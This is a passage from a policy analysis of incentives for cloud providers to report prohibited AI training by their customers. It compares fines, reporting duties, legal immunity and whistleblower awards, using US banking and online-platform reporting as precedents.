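As the fine rises, providers report more of the prohibited rentals, but the government finds fewer of them. Takáts suggested lower fines or a fee for each report. With a $10 million fine, a fee of $45,000 per report would bring the number of reports back down to ten.

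Takáts found that American banks filed more reports while money laundering prosecutions fell, which is consistent with the model. Other things also changed in those years, so this evidence is suggestive at best. The model's result also depends on the government being unable to rank the reports. A cloud provider could state in each report how many chips were used, how old the customer company is and which country its payments come from, which would let BIS rank the reports.

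American bank regulators have been moving in roughly the direction Takáts recommended. Under rules they proposed in 2026, they would focus enforcement on what the Federal Reserve's version calls "significant or systemic" failures and give less attention to technical ones.

### Online platforms and the duty without a search

Under American law, by contrast, a platform that knows of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a nonprofit clearinghouse. The statute expressly does not require platforms to search for such material. Since 2024, the largest platforms have risked fines of up to $850,000 for a first willful failure to report.

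The center received 36.2 million reports in 2023. Meta's services made more than 30.6 million of them, Google made about 1.47 million and Apple made 267. Differences in customers' behavior surely don't account for a gap that large. Meta scanned for known images on a huge scale, while Apple mostly did not look for them. Every company had the same duty to report, so the duty explains little of the difference.

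Reports fell to 20.5 million in 2024. The center attributed the drop partly to a change that lets platforms bundle related reports, and partly to end-to-end encryption, which keeps platforms from seeing their users' messages. Confidential computing could similarly limit what cloud providers can see and report.

The number of reports has caused trouble here too. In 2024, Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues at the Stanford Internet Observatory interviewed platform staff and police about the system. They found that officers had trouble telling which reports were urgent, partly because platforms often left out helpful details.

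Requiring platforms to search would raise a constitutional problem. A court could treat a company that searches on the government's orders as a government agent, and throw out evidence it found without a warrant.

A cloud provider already knows from its billing records how many chips a customer uses, so a duty to report large rentals would require no searching. Reporting who owns a customer is more like the platforms' problem, because a provider that must report only what it knows will have little to report if it asks few questions. The 2024 proposal would have dealt with this by requiring providers to identify foreign customers as well as report their large training runs. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024) adds that providers would have had to certify their identification programs every year, and that Commerce could have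 audited them.

### Immunity for reports made in good faith

Legal immunity can make a firm less reluctant to report, but it doesn't give the firm an incentive to do so. Congress gave banks this immunity, but courts disagree about how far it extends. One federal appeals court has held that it protects a bank only if the bank's suspicion was in good faith, while another found no such condition in the statute.

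Cloud providers may need immunity more than banks did. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids a company that offers computing services to the public from voluntarily giving the government records about a customer. The exceptions include emergencies that threaten someone's life, customer consent, and reports of child abuse material, but Congress has not written one for suspected prohibited training. A provider could probably rely on a consent clause in its contract, but a cautious lawyer might well advise against volunteering a customer's login records on that basis alone.

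One section of a statute could permit cloud providers to report suspected prohibited training and bar lawsuits over those reports. Requiring good faith seems sensible, since a provider could otherwise use reports to harass a customer that competes with it in AI.

Banks also have legal protection when they share suspicions with one another. According to FinCEN, more than 7,200 financial institutions have registered to do so, and about 65,000 suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025 mentioned such sharing. That is only 1.4 percent of all reports, but similar protection could help cloud providers catch a customer that splits one training run among several of them.

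### Whistleblower awards

Employees can collect whistleblower awards, though their company can't, and a provider that expects its employees to report has less to gain from silence. In the Norwegian example, disclosure became worthwhile at a 50 percent chance of detection, and BIS had perhaps a 10 percent chance of finding the tenant on its own. An additional, independent 45 percent chance that an employee reports the tenant would raise the total to just over 50 percent. At 10 to 30 percent of a $25 million fine, that employee would receive between $2.5 million and $7.5 million.

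The law allows awards of that size in sanctions cases, but the program has been slow to start. In December 2022, Congress extended FinCEN's awards to violations of the main sanctions statutes, set a minimum award of 10 percent, and created a dedicated fund to pay them, according to Debevoise's *FinCEN Proposes Whistleblower Program to Encourage Tips on Anti-Money Laundering* (2026). FinCEN did not propose rules for applying until 2026. To qualify for an award, a case must bring in more than $1 million in penalties (Mayer Brown 2026).

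In May 2026, FinCEN told whistleblowers they could apply for awards once it had a final rule. By October, it was seeking tips about Iran in seven more languages, and its website explained how to submit an application, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Issues Seven Foreign-Language Translations of Iran Whistleblower Bulletin* (2026).

FinCEN evaluated 198 new tips and referrals in fiscal year 2025, while financial firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports. A good insider tip may be more useful than thousands of routine filings, but awards for tips are unlikely to replace a reporting duty.

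Those awards do not cover a violation of export controls alone, such as an unlicensed rental to a Chinese company that is not under sanctions. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would extend awards to such violations. The Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). The House appears not to have acted on it, and the bill will lapse if the House does not act before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

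Under the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, a whistleblower of any nationality, such as a technician at a data center in Malaysia, could receive 10 to 30 percent of the fine that BIS collects. BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a tip was credible. An employer that fired the whistleblower could have to reinstate them with double back pay.

The bill generally excludes compliance and audit staff from awards unless they told the company and 120 days have passed. The Justice Department also gives a company 120 days to disclose after an internal complaint. A provider whose compliance officer reports a concern internally would therefore have about four months to disclose before that officer could qualify for an award by reporting to BIS, though other employees could go to BIS immediately.

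Awards are a much weaker incentive to report when only the customer is at fault, because both programs pay a share of the money the government collects, and a shell company in Singapore with no assets may never pay its fine. An employee who wants an award therefore has more reason to report a solvent employer than a customer that has vanished.

### How the four designs compare

| Design | The provider broke a rule | Only the customer did | There is only suspicion |
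|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty credit | Cuts the fine by about half | A small credit toward a case that may never come | Almost nothing |
| Duty to report | Brings out the facts, but may cost the provider its credit | Produces reports | Produces many reports, most of them false alarms |
| Immunity for good-faith reports | Doesn't touch the provider's own penalty | Removes the legal risk of reporting | Removes the legal risk of reporting |
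| Awards for employees | Makes silence riskier | Pays only if the customer pays a fine | Pays nothing unless the suspicion proves right |

Of the measures in the table, only a duty to report gives a company much reason to report a customer when the company itself has done nothing wrong. Any such duty should come with immunity from lawsuits over those reports, which would cost the government almost nothing. Without immunity, a provider that reported a customer to avoid a fine would risk being sued.

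Given the bank and platform figures, the reporting duty should probably be narrow. It could apply to rentals above a threshold that Commerce adjusts every year and to a short list of warning signs, such as payment from an embargoed country. Fines for missing a report could be moderate.

Government agencies can also ask companies about specific suspects instead of waiting for reports. In fiscal year 2025, law enforcement sent financial institutions 1,065 requests through FinCEN about named people it reasonably suspected, and received 64,259 positive responses. BIS could similarly send cloud providers the names of suspected front companies. That would produce far fewer false alarms, but it would find only customers BIS already suspected.

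### When a duty to report takes away the credit

The agencies give self-disclosure credit for information that a firm did not have to provide. A new reporting duty could therefore remove the credit in the one situation where it is worth a lot. Suppose a law requires providers to report suspected prohibited training to the Commerce Department, and a provider files a report on a Chinese tenant. The report names the tenant and gives the number of chips, which is enough to show that the provider needed a license and didn't have one. Each agency would treat the provider differently:

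- **Justice Department.** Its policy excludes firms that already had a duty to disclose the misconduct to the department itself. A duty to tell Commerce would not disqualify the provider on that wording. But Commerce could pass the report to prosecutors before the provider gets to them, so the provider would have to notify both at about the same time.
- **BIS.** It withholds credit if it has already learned much the same thing from another source and an agency has opened an inquiry. The provider's own report is not another source. A report from a reseller or a rival provider about the same tenant would be, and a general duty makes such reports far more likely.
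- **OFAC.** It gives no credit for a disclosure that an agency ordered or suggested. Whether a standing legal duty counts as an order is unclear.

Prosecutors have already had to decide whether to offer self-disclosure terms to companies that have separate reporting duties. The Justice Department's National Security Division excluded financial institutions for this reason when it first published its terms in 2016, but included them in 2019.

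Congress could avoid the conflict by limiting the duty to the customer's conduct and specifying that a provider's later disclosure of its own violation can still count as voluntary. It could also treat the customer report as the short first notice that BIS already accepts, which would give the provider 180 days to send a full account and keep its credit.

Reports from other firms are harder to deal with. The law could give a provider a grace period, perhaps 60 days, in which it would keep its credit for self-disclosure even if another firm had already reported the same customer. But the government would then be reducing penalties in return for information it already had, which is why OFAC refused a similar request from exporters whose banks had reported them. A provider that knows its reseller must report the customer also has a reason to report to BIS first, much like a cartel member that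 distrusts its partners, and a grace period would remove that reason. A smaller discount during the grace period would keep some of the pressure to report first without denying all credit to a provider that reported a week after another firm.

### Privacy, customer trust and foreign competitors

The privacy objection is based on experience with bank reports. Banks hand over millions of customers' records without a warrant, and investigators search them freely. Coin Center, a cryptocurrency policy group, describes a letter in which lawmakers allege that FinCEN and the FBI may have circulated broad search criteria and encouraged banks to report any customers who matched. If so, a system meant for reporting suspicious activity was used to search the records of people nobody suspected. A government register of who is training which AI models could be used in the same way.

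Supporters can reply that customers who rent 700 advanced chips are nearly all companies, and that a report needs only the customer's identity, the number of chips and the dates. Congress could require a court order for anything more. This reply is reasonable as long as the threshold stays high. But the $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions was worth much more when the Treasury set it, and inflation has since extended reporting to smaller transactions.

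Customers may also distrust a provider that reports on them. Welch and Fist asked whether a French AI lab would want its American cloud provider, often a direct competitor, to track what kind of models it was developing. The worry was fair, because the 2024 proposal would have made providers report details of a customer's training practices. Welch and Fist suggest chip features that could verify facts about a training run without revealing the code. A simpler remedy is to leave details about the model out of the report and include only chip counts and dates, which the provider already has in its billing records.

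The objection about foreign competitors is harder to answer. Welch and Fist pointed out that customers can often replace American cloud services with foreign ones, and that the government may be better off keeping a suspicious customer on an American service, where it can watch them. According to Gibson Dunn, the 2024 proposal would have required Commerce to consider, before restricting a customer or country, whether the restriction put American providers at a "significant competitive disadvantage".

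BIS has a stronger reply now than it did in 2024, because the November 2026 rule covers American chips in foreign-owned data centers. BIS could make reporting a condition of the licenses for those chips, which would bind both Norwegian and American providers. A customer with something to hide would then have to find a provider that needs no license, or one that uses chips from Huawei or another company outside BIS's control. How many customers would move depends on how good those alternatives are, which can change faster than a reporting law can.
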